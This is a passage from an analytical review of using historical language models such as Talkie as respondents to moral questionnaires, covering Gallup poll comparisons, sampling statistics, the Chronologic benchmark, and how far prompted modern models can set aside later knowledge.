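In 1936, Gallup asked whether people approved of "a married woman earning money in business or industry" if her husband was able to support her. In the new version, the model has to complete a sentence about a wife who takes "a paying job" although her husband earns enough for them both. This keeps the act and the condition nearly the same but omits the word "approve," so the model has to supply the evaluation.

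About four in five of Gallup's respondents said no. They answered during the Great Depression, when many people saw a working wife as taking a job from a man with a family to feed. Talkie's text ends just over a year after the crash of 1929, and much of it is from the nineteenth century, when people who objected to a wife working were more likely to be concerned about her duties at home. The question passes the fourth criterion because its words make sense in both periods, but the same answer could express either concern. The model's reasons might show which one it had picked up.

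The question on birth control changed more. Gallup had asked about an organized campaign that few people today could identify. The rewritten sentence begins "For married couples to use means to limit the number of their children." Someone in 1936 could have limited their own family and still disliked the campaigners. The poll result therefore no longer exactly matches the question, and a difference between Talkie and the poll could come from the rewriting alone. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the question about schools, where they describe the poll result as one step removed from the new wording.

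### A one-word verdict, then a reason

Completing a sentence is a natural task for a language model, particularly one trained on text without rating scales. There is no list of options, so the model can't favor the first one. The model also chooses its own word for the verdict, and a historian could learn things from that word that a rating from 0 to 5 wouldn't show. If a model of 1700 called an act "sinful" and a model of 1860 called it "improper," they would be expressing different kinds of disapproval. The experiment didn't use this information, because it reduced the verdicts to good, bad or neither.

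The researchers wrote two to five versions of each sentence and tried them on the model. One began "For a woman to end a pregnancy is," and Talkie completed it as if it were about childbirth. Adding the word "deliberately" fixed this. When sentences opened with the amount spent on public relief, Talkie completed them with a size instead of a judgment, and it continued one version of the sentence about married women's work with a verb.

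These failures were easy to notice because the model answered in words. On a six-point scale, a model that took "end a pregnancy" to mean childbirth might have given a 5, and a researcher would have recorded strong approval of abortion with no sign of the mistake. Numerical answers would probably also hide some of the misunderstandings that could affect a historical model's MFQ scores. Having the model complete a version of each item in words would be an easy way to look for them.

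Talkie's reasons were harder to get than its verdicts. When the sentence continued with "because," Talkie tended to repeat its verdict as the reason. Instructing it not to argue in circles didn't help, and words from the instruction turned up in its answers. The researchers solved the problem in two steps. They first had the model complete the sentence with a one-word judgment. Then they put that word into the sentence, added "The reason is that," and limited the answer to twelve words.

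The researchers sampled 25 answers per question at temperature 1, a setting at which the model draws each word according to the probabilities it assigns. The reasons almost never repeated, so they could identify a majority side but not a most common answer. They read the answers and picked one, unedited, to represent the model, favoring coherent answers first and then those on the majority side. Talkie's chosen answer in favor of the death penalty was that no punishment could be too harsh for "a crime so dreadful" as murder, and its chosen answer on spanking was that it is justifiable because it stops the child "from doing worse."

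Talkie's verdict on interracial marriage is "unsuccessful," because racial differences are "hostile to harmony in marriage." This predicts how such marriages turn out, although the researchers had rejected survey questions that called for predictions. A writer who thought these marriages usually failed would probably have disapproved of them, but could have blamed other people's prejudice for the failures. Leaving the verdict open lets the model answer in the period's vocabulary, but someone then has to decide which words count as moral judgments.

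Twenty-five samples are enough to identify a clear majority but not to identify a narrow one reliably. If Talkie completed a sentence favorably 60 percent of the time, a majority of 25 samples would still be unfavorable about 15 percent of the time. The estimated share of favorable answers would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, not including the effect of using a single wording. The researchers report that the answers on euthanasia and spanking were split. A survey of the model should give the share of each answer, because a single reference answer has to take one side.

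In 94 of 300 initial samples, GPT-5.5 commented on the question instead of taking a position, much as the chatbots tested by Röttger and colleagues did. The researchers therefore restricted it to two directions. They also fixed its side and grounds at the most common ones, and made it use a different verdict word for each of the twelve questions. Some of the contrast between the two models comes from this difference in method, though it probably didn't determine the direction of most answers.

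### Five matches out of eight

For the eight Gallup questions, the researchers compared the direction of Talkie's answers with the majority opinion in the polls, and the two agreed on five. They had not used the poll results to choose the questions or the model's answers.

A model that guessed would do this well quite often. With two equally likely directions for each of eight questions, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns of matches and mismatches. Exactly five matches can occur in 56 ways, six in 28, seven in 8 and eight in 1, which makes 93 patterns with five or more:

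| Matches, out of 8 | Chance of at least this many by guessing |
|---|---|
| 5 | 93/256 = 36% |
| 6 | 37/256 = 14% |
| 7 | 9/256 = 3.5% |
| 8 | 1/256 = 0.4% |

Talkie would have needed at least seven matches for a result that guessing produces less than 5 percent of the time. Yakura and colleagues also give the count without the abortion question, because the 1962 poll concerned a specific case while the rewritten question is general. Talkie then matches on five of seven questions, and guessing would match on at least five 23 percent of the time (29/128).

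The result isn't evidence that Talkie was guessing either. A model that matched public opinion on three quarters of all such questions would get exactly five out of eight about 21 percent of the time, compared with about 22 percent for a guessing model, so five matches hardly favor one over the other. A larger set of questions would separate them much better, because guessing would produce 30 or more matches out of 40 only about 0.1 percent of the time. The 41 questions that passed the screening could nearly provide such a test, but the ones from the General Social Survey have no poll results from before 1972.

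Guessing is also an easy standard to beat. In 1936 most of Gallup's respondents disapproved of married women working, and in 1969 most disapproved of sex before marriage. A model that completed every sentence with "wrong" would match both results without having learned anything specific about either subject. Researchers should report how many results such a model would match, because a historical model has to do better than that before its agreement with the polls means much.

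The comparison also uses only the direction of opinion, so a model that gave favorable answers in 13 of 25 samples would count as matching a poll in which 90 percent approved. Comparing the model's share of favorable answers with the poll's would be a harder test and make better use of the same samples.

The polls were taken 6 to 39 years after Talkie's cutoff, so a mismatch could mean that opinion had changed since 1930, and a match could be a coincidence. Yakura and colleagues accept this and treat agreement as evidence about the model's "voice" rather than as a test against opinion of its own time. They say no survey from the 1930s exists for these topics. But the questions on married women's work and birth control both date from 1936, although the birth control question asked about the movement, not the practice. These two would be the fairest comparisons, but the published count doesn't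 show whether Talkie matched them.

### Four requirements for a valid inference

The twelve questions were the main material for an experiment with 240 people in the United States and Britain. Each person talked with either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and tried to predict its verdicts. Those who talked with Talkie ended up with a lower estimate of how much people a century ago valued being kind and honest. The experiment measures how talking to the model affects present-day views, not what anyone believed in 1930.

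Yakura and colleagues are careful about this difference. They do infer that contact with the historical model changed what participants thought of the past. They do not infer that Talkie's verdicts were common in 1930, or that its cutoff date alone produced the effect. In the terms of Poibeau's validity ladder, they make no population-level claim about the past. They set out four requirements for studies of this kind:

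| Requirement | What researchers should report | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Historical grounding | The texts behind the model, what it is supposed to represent, and any check against evidence from the period | Readers take a partial written record for what people believed |
| Temporal integrity | Whether each part of the system, as people used it, is free of later information | Later material gets in through training, prompts or safety filters |
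| Interaction specification | What participants met, and how the researchers chose it | The choice of questions, prompts or answers creates the contrast |
| Comparative attribution | What the comparison model shares with the historical one, and what it doesn't | Differences in style or ability produce an effect that researchers credit to the date |

The requirements are for experiments on living people, but they apply almost unchanged to a moral questionnaire. The poll comparison is the study's own check on historical grounding, and it is too small to support much. Talkie's makers list the types of text they used, which is less detail than a historian would want. Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) criticize the model on these grounds in *The Archive is Not a Toy*. According to the summary in Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026), they argue that white, male and elite voices dominate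 the training text, and that the resulting bigoted answers appear as historical truth. They call for the release of the training data and for historians and archivists to help design such models. Releasing the data would be especially useful for questionnaires, because researchers could find the passages on interracial marriage, for example, that Talkie was trained on and see who wrote them.

Yakura and colleagues suggest a more direct test of grounding, in which a researcher trains a historical model further on one person's writings up to some date and compares its answers with what that person wrote later. The answers could then be checked against a documented record instead of a vague idea of an era's opinion. The test would work best for people who wrote a great deal, such as politicians and clergymen, so it would be of little use for groups missing from the archive.

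Temporal integrity is a weak point, both because of the leaks that Talkie's makers describe and because of how they taught it to converse. After training on etiquette manuals and similar books, the model practiced following instructions while Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged its responses. Its average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The last round of training used conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues concede that feedback from a modern model inevitably makes the behavior anachronistic, and report that an earlier version came out of this stage "speaking in listicles." A slight preference for the moral judgments that Claude rated highly would be much harder to detect than a preference for numbered lists.

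It therefore matters which version of Talkie gave the verdicts, and the paper is inconsistent about this. One appendix describes the historical model as having no instruction tuning, while another refers to the instruction-tuned Talkie that participants used. Both versions exist, and the researchers may have used the base model for the sentences and the tuned one for the conversations. That would fit the trouble they had giving Talkie instructions, but they don't say so. In tests by Luo and colleagues, the tuned version was worse at predicting the writing of its own period. It needed 1.32 bits per byte to encode text from before the cutoff, compared with 1.14 for the base model.

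The study does best on interaction specification, since it documents the rejected questions, the failed wordings and the rule for picking answers. On comparative attribution, Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5.5 differs from Talkie in size, style and ability, and that participants knew which model was historical. They recommend Talkie's web-trained twin for a closer comparison. They also suggest a series of models with cutoffs from 1900 to 2000, which would vary the date while keeping the training method the same.

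The twin already suits a moral questionnaire, because both models come in a base version and can complete the same prompts. If 22 of 25 completions from Talkie expressed disapproval of the married woman's job, and only 3 of 25 from the twin did, neither size nor architecture could explain the gap, but the kinds of text and the transcription errors still could. A researcher could test the effect of the kinds of text by training two smaller models only on newspapers, one on papers from the 1920s and the other on papers from the 2020s. To test the effect of transcription errors, the researcher could add typical ones to the modern papers and see whether the answers changed.

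## Chronologic: historical and present-day models compared on period writing

Ted Underwood and six colleagues have compared Talkie with its web-trained twin, though on period writing rather than moral questions. Their benchmark, *Chronologic*, also covers chatbots as recent as GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark is relevant to moral questionnaires because a model that can't write like an English clergyman of 1860 is unlikely to answer a question about obedience as he would have. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, since a model may imitate his prose well and still get his opinions wrong.

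The benchmark has 866 questions about English writing from 1831 to 1930. Nearly all the correct answers come from 187 texts of the time, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels. The team avoided famous authors, whose books a commercial model might have memorized, and looked for underrepresented ones, including a formerly enslaved man and writers published in Bombay and Peking. To check for memorization, they blanked out obscure names in 16 of the books, and four models supplied none of them in 240 tries.

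Every question specifies whose answer is expected. One is about how central the British politician Thomas Babington Macaulay was to Western education in India, and its context is a 1922 history by Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician and nationalist. The correct answer is Basu's, that Indians had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote his famous memorandum on education. One of the wrong answers is a passage from an official British report of 1882. The passage is authentic period prose, but it gives Macaulay much of the credit, which a nationalist would not have done.

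Another question is about the soul after death, and its correct answer comes from a Theosophist magazine of 1903. Some of the wrong answers become correct when the question is given with a different religious context. The benchmark thus allows for disagreement within a period, which a single purity score for 1903 would hide.

### Scoring by probability

The first of the two scoring methods uses the probabilities that a model assigns to the authentic answer and to three to seven distractors, which are factually wrong or in the wrong style. The team summarizes them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between probability and truth:

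Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the model gives an option, and y is 1 for the authentic answer and 0 for a distractor (or 0.5 for a few that the editors judged partly acceptable). Lower scores are better. If a model gives the authentic answer a probability of 0.6 and each of four distractors 0.1, its score is (0.4² + 4 × 0.1²) / 5 = 0.04.

In this table, the last column gives the Brier score, and the others show how often the authentic answer was the most probable one, in percent:

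| Model | Filling gaps | Writing in context | Knowledge and inference | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, base | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 | 0.1574 |
| Talkie's web-trained twin, base | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 | 0.1627 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period text | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 | 0.1601 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, not fine-tuned | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 | 0.1628 |

Talkie has the best score in every column, but its Brier score is still poor. A model that gave five options equal probability would score 0.16, and Talkie is only about as well calibrated as that. The team accepts that no model yet scores well enough for research that relies on these probabilities.

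The modern models did worse than chance at filling gaps because the answers are long enough for style to affect their probability, and the models gave modern-sounding distractors a higher probability than the real passage. Fine-tuning on only 14.6 million tokens of period text from 119 books fixed most of this, raising Qwen's accuracy at filling gaps from 8.6 to 36.2 percent. The gain was much smaller on writing in context, where the social perspective matters more.

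### Scoring by free answers

In the second method, the model writes its own answer and another model judges it. For 520 simpler questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the model's answer with the authentic one and passed it if it was at least as good. For the other 346, which include all the writing tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 compared the model's answer with each authentic answer and each distractor. The team converted the results to a scale on which authentic answers average 90.

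| Model | Filling gaps | Writing in context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, base | 1.5 | 12.6 | 20.3 |
| Talkie-1930, instruction-tuned | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, instruction-tuned | 19.1 | 20.2 | 50.2 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

To check the automatic ranking, the team showed 90 pairs of answers to human readers, two per pair. The readers agreed with each other 66.7 percent of the time and with the ranking 68.9 percent of the time, so the ranking is about as reliable as a single expert. The team estimates that each 10-point gap in writing scores adds 5 percentage points to the chance that a reader prefers the higher-scoring model's answer. At that rate, readers would prefer GPT-5.6 to the tuned Talkie, which scores 39 points lower, about 70 percent of the time.

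The ranking seems to reverse between the two methods, but the GPT models have results only for the second, because probabilities are hard to measure meaningfully for closed models and models that reason before answering. GPT-6 Astra's performance on the first is therefore unknown. Talkie's base version has a better Brier score than its instruction-tuned version, but instruction tuning raises the writing score from 12.6 to 32.9.

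### Which method a questionnaire resembles

A free answer shows that a model can produce at least one suitable response, perhaps after a long chain of reasoning, but a survey has to measure how common each response was. Suppose 60 percent of clergymen in 1860 would have agreed with an item and 40 percent disagreed. A model that always wrote a convincing answer on the majority side could get full marks for free writing, but surveying it would give 100 percent agreement. Only the model's probabilities can show the split, so a questionnaire score meant to represent a population needs the accuracy that the first method tests.

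The resemblance depends on how the researcher gets the score. Reading a base model's probabilities for the digits 0 to 5 is close to the first method, while recording the digit that a chatbot types is close to the second. These two ways of scoring can give different answers for the same model. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as survey respondents, also raises this problem.

Neither method tests answers given as digits, however, and much of Talkie's advantage comes from recognizing period style, which a digit doesn't have. Underwood's team suggests an experiment that would keep the advantage. A researcher would measure how the probability of each piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book changes with the stated date, country or genre. This would be a moral questionnaire in the period's own words. It would work best with pairs of authentic passages from opposite sides of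 a dispute, such as two sermons on whether wives must obey their husbands, because a preference for period style would then raise both probabilities alike.

Free answers have another weakness as a measure of opinion. Some distractors are authentic answers with the meaning reversed, and the judge preferred these to the models' own answers 44 percent of the time. The judge evidently rewards period wording substantially even when the meaning is the opposite of what the author believed, which on a questionnaire would turn agreement into disagreement. When models were scored by probability, the reversed version ranked above the original only 17 percent of the time, though this may be partly because some reversed sentences are awkward.

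### Wrong contexts and caricature

To check whether the stated context affects the answers, the team gave GPT-5.4 the same questions with the contexts shuffled. Its scores fell by 6 points for filling gaps, 7 for knowledge and inference, and 14 for writing (from 68.0 to 54.3). So the model uses the context, especially in writing, where the social perspective matters most. But even with the wrong contexts, it scored higher on writing than GPT-4.1 did with the right ones (44.0), which suggests that general writing ability accounts for much of the score.

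Researchers could run a similar check on any role-prompted questionnaire. If a model gives the same MFQ answers when prompted to answer as a Quaker of 1860 and as an army officer of 1860, the role is having no effect. Different answers would be harder to interpret, because there are no authentic MFQ answers from 1860 to check them against.

Stereotypes are one possible source of the differences. When GPT-6 Astra is asked for prose from a particular date, a program trained to date prose usually places the result within about four years of it. But when the team read answers from recent leading models, they found that the models tend to exaggerate whatever departs from present-day social norms. The models add out-of-place "thees and thous" to dialogue for nineteenth-century novels, and may make female characters excessively pious. The team doesn't report how often this happens.

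This error is especially bad for a moral questionnaire because many of the items concern matters on which the past differs from present norms. A model that makes women too pious in dialogue would probably also give them high scores on chastity and God's approval. It might overstate obedience and the separate roles of the sexes for the same reason. Care and fairness scores would change less, since kindness to the weak is not a conspicuously old-fashioned value. The model would then score high on authority and purity and ordinary on care and fairness, which is what most researchers would expect of the nineteenth century anyway. Subtracting one foundation's score from another's removes a uniform response bias, but it would not remove this one.

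Models exaggerate differences between present-day groups too. In *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025), models predicted the positions of Republicans and Democrats on questions from a long-running American election survey. The predicted positions were further apart than the parties' real positions, and further apart than people's predictions. The exaggeration was inconsistent across the moral foundations, so a researcher can't correct it by shrinking every gap by the same amount.

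### Surveys of recent decades, answered from memory

Two studies from 2026 asked models about survey answers from specific years and mostly found the opposite error. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) had four models estimate how people in 40 countries had answered the World Values Survey in various years since about 1999. The questions covered topics close to the MFQ's, such as obedience, religious faith and national pride. In the ten countries whose values had moved in a clear direction, the models captured only part of the change, with medians ranging from 45 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 68 percent for Qwen3.6-Plus.

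In the four countries with the most stable values, every model also showed more change than the surveys did. In six other countries, values had moved one way and then turned back. The four models reproduced these reversals in four of 24 cases. Their results seem to reflect a general assumption that societies modernize, with limited knowledge of when particular ones did. That assumption would be a poor guide to the nineteenth century if, say, attitudes to drink or Sabbath-keeping became stricter for a few decades and then relaxed.

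*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,360 pairs of survey results, each pair covering the same question in the same country in two different years between 1985 and 2022. Canadian attitudes to abortion, for example, changed markedly between 1999 and 2022, but Llama 3.3 gave similar estimates for both years. Across six models, in 80 to 87 percent of the pairs with a noticeable change, both of a model's estimates were closer to the same one of the two survey results. Naming the year improved 20 to 44 percent of the estimates and made a similar share worse.

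Where opinion had changed most, naming the older year did improve the estimates on average for all six models. A date might therefore be more useful for 1850, when opinion differed from today's more than it did in 1999. But the models captured a smaller share of the change when the change was larger.

Some studies may find exaggeration and others too little change because they set different tasks. Daryani's and Saha's teams asked for the percentage of a population that would choose each answer, while *Chronologic* asks a model to write as a particular kind of person. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that chatbots playing survey participants roughly doubled the differences between groups. The dates may also matter, because there is a popular stereotype of the Victorians but hardly one of Canadians in 1999.

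The choice of task could make a large difference to a score. Suppose that average concern for purity was 3.5 in 1850 and is 2.0 today. A model that captured 58 percent of the change, the median for GPT-5.5 in the study by Daryani and colleagues, would estimate the 1850 average at about 2.9. A model that doubled the change would estimate it at 5.0, the top of the scale. A researcher would have no survey from 1850 to check which estimate was closer.

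### Telling a model to forget

A role-prompted model also has to set aside what it learned about later events. As described earlier, instructions to do this often fail when a later event affects a question only indirectly. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* also tested words whose meanings had changed. For instance, a model told that its knowledge stopped around 2010 should define "TikTok" as the sound of a clock. The success rate was about 70 percent, but the test counted any shift toward the older meaning as a success, even if the definition was still partly modern. A model could therefore pass such a test on "disgusting" and still interpret the word mainly in its present sense when answering the MFQ item.

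Better prompts help somewhat. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* had models restate the cutoff date and then recall relevant facts with their dates. On a filtered set of the indirect questions, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5 to 66.4 percent. Telling it to think step by step lowered the rate to 25.1 percent, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later events. The restating method also raised Llama 3.3's average from 72.0 to 89.5 percent on questions about 900 historical events since the thirteenth century. However, those questions only asked whether a named event had ever occurred, and moral attitudes have no such names for a model to avoid.

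Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a more sensitive test in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. They gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models had probably seen the outcomes of some questions in training, while the other outcomes came too late for any model to have seen them. If the instruction had worked, the forecasts would have been about equally good for both kinds of question, but it closed only 48 percent of the gap in Brier scores.

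The questions with unknown outcomes might have been harder, so the team also compared two models on the same set of questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text extended past that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training text did not, scored 0.204 (lower is better). The two were about equally good on questions whose outcomes were in neither model's training text. Outcomes that DeepSeek was supposed to ignore had therefore evidently improved its forecasts on the 2024 questions.

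The gap was larger for reasoning models, even though 98.8 percent of their written reasoning contained no reference to anything after the cutoff. This seems to conflict with the finding in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* that reasoning models did much better on indirect questions. But that study recorded only which of two answers a model chose, and a forecast can reveal an influence too weak to change that choice. In a moral survey, a model could justify its answer entirely from scripture and duty while modern attitudes still affected the number it gave, so a convincing explanation is only weak evidence that the answer is free of modern influence.

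### Naivety or reflection

In 2025, Underwood and colleagues tentatively concluded that simulating the past reliably might require a model trained without any later text. Some answers from prompted present-day models had included disclaimers that something was "not yet known" in 1914, which no one in 1914 would have written.

The 2026 paper, which all three of those researchers also worked on, is more open to the other approach. It suggests that the first plausible historical chatbots may come from "higher levels of self-conscious reflection" rather than from keeping models ignorant. Scores for writing in context rose from 26.0 for GPT-4o to 71.7 for GPT-5.6 in about two years, though probably no company was working on this task specifically. Reasoning models can also recognize many of their own failures. They picked the authentic passage 71 to 84 percent of the time when it was shown beside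 one of their own poor answers.

Claude Opus 5 could explain such judgments in some detail. It identified an imitation 1870s fashion column partly because three clauses about a sleeve named neither its fabric nor its type, whereas a real columnist would have told readers what to ask for. Underwood's team compares this use of knowledge to the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer's view that people understand the past by bringing their own perspective into contact with it rather than erasing that perspective. Historians similarly use their knowledge of later usage to spot forgeries.

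Talkie was also imprecise about dates, even though it wasn't trained on later text. The tuned version's answers sounded on average 12.6 years too late, compared with 4.0 for GPT-6 Astra. Talkie was trained on text from a long period all at once, and nothing in that training required it to distinguish the writing of 1840 from that of 1920.

The case for reflection already looks strong for a chatbot that students talk to, but it is weaker for a moral questionnaire, because a well-informed model's answer may be a good summary of what later historians have written about the period. If GPT-6 Astra gives Victorians a high purity score, it may have learned this from scholarship on Victorian prudery, in which case the score can't confirm that scholarship. Talkie has had much less exposure to later interpretations, although the tuned version is not entirely free of them because Claude played a part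 in its instruction tuning.

Researchers could use a historical base model to assign probabilities to statements in period language. A reasoning model could check those statements for modern phrases beforehand, then check the historical model's explanations for anachronisms. The reasoning model would suit this role because it is better at criticizing than imitating. However, this check would work only on text. Claude Opus 5 could recognize the false fashion column from its missing fabrics, but a list of numbers would contain no comparable clue.
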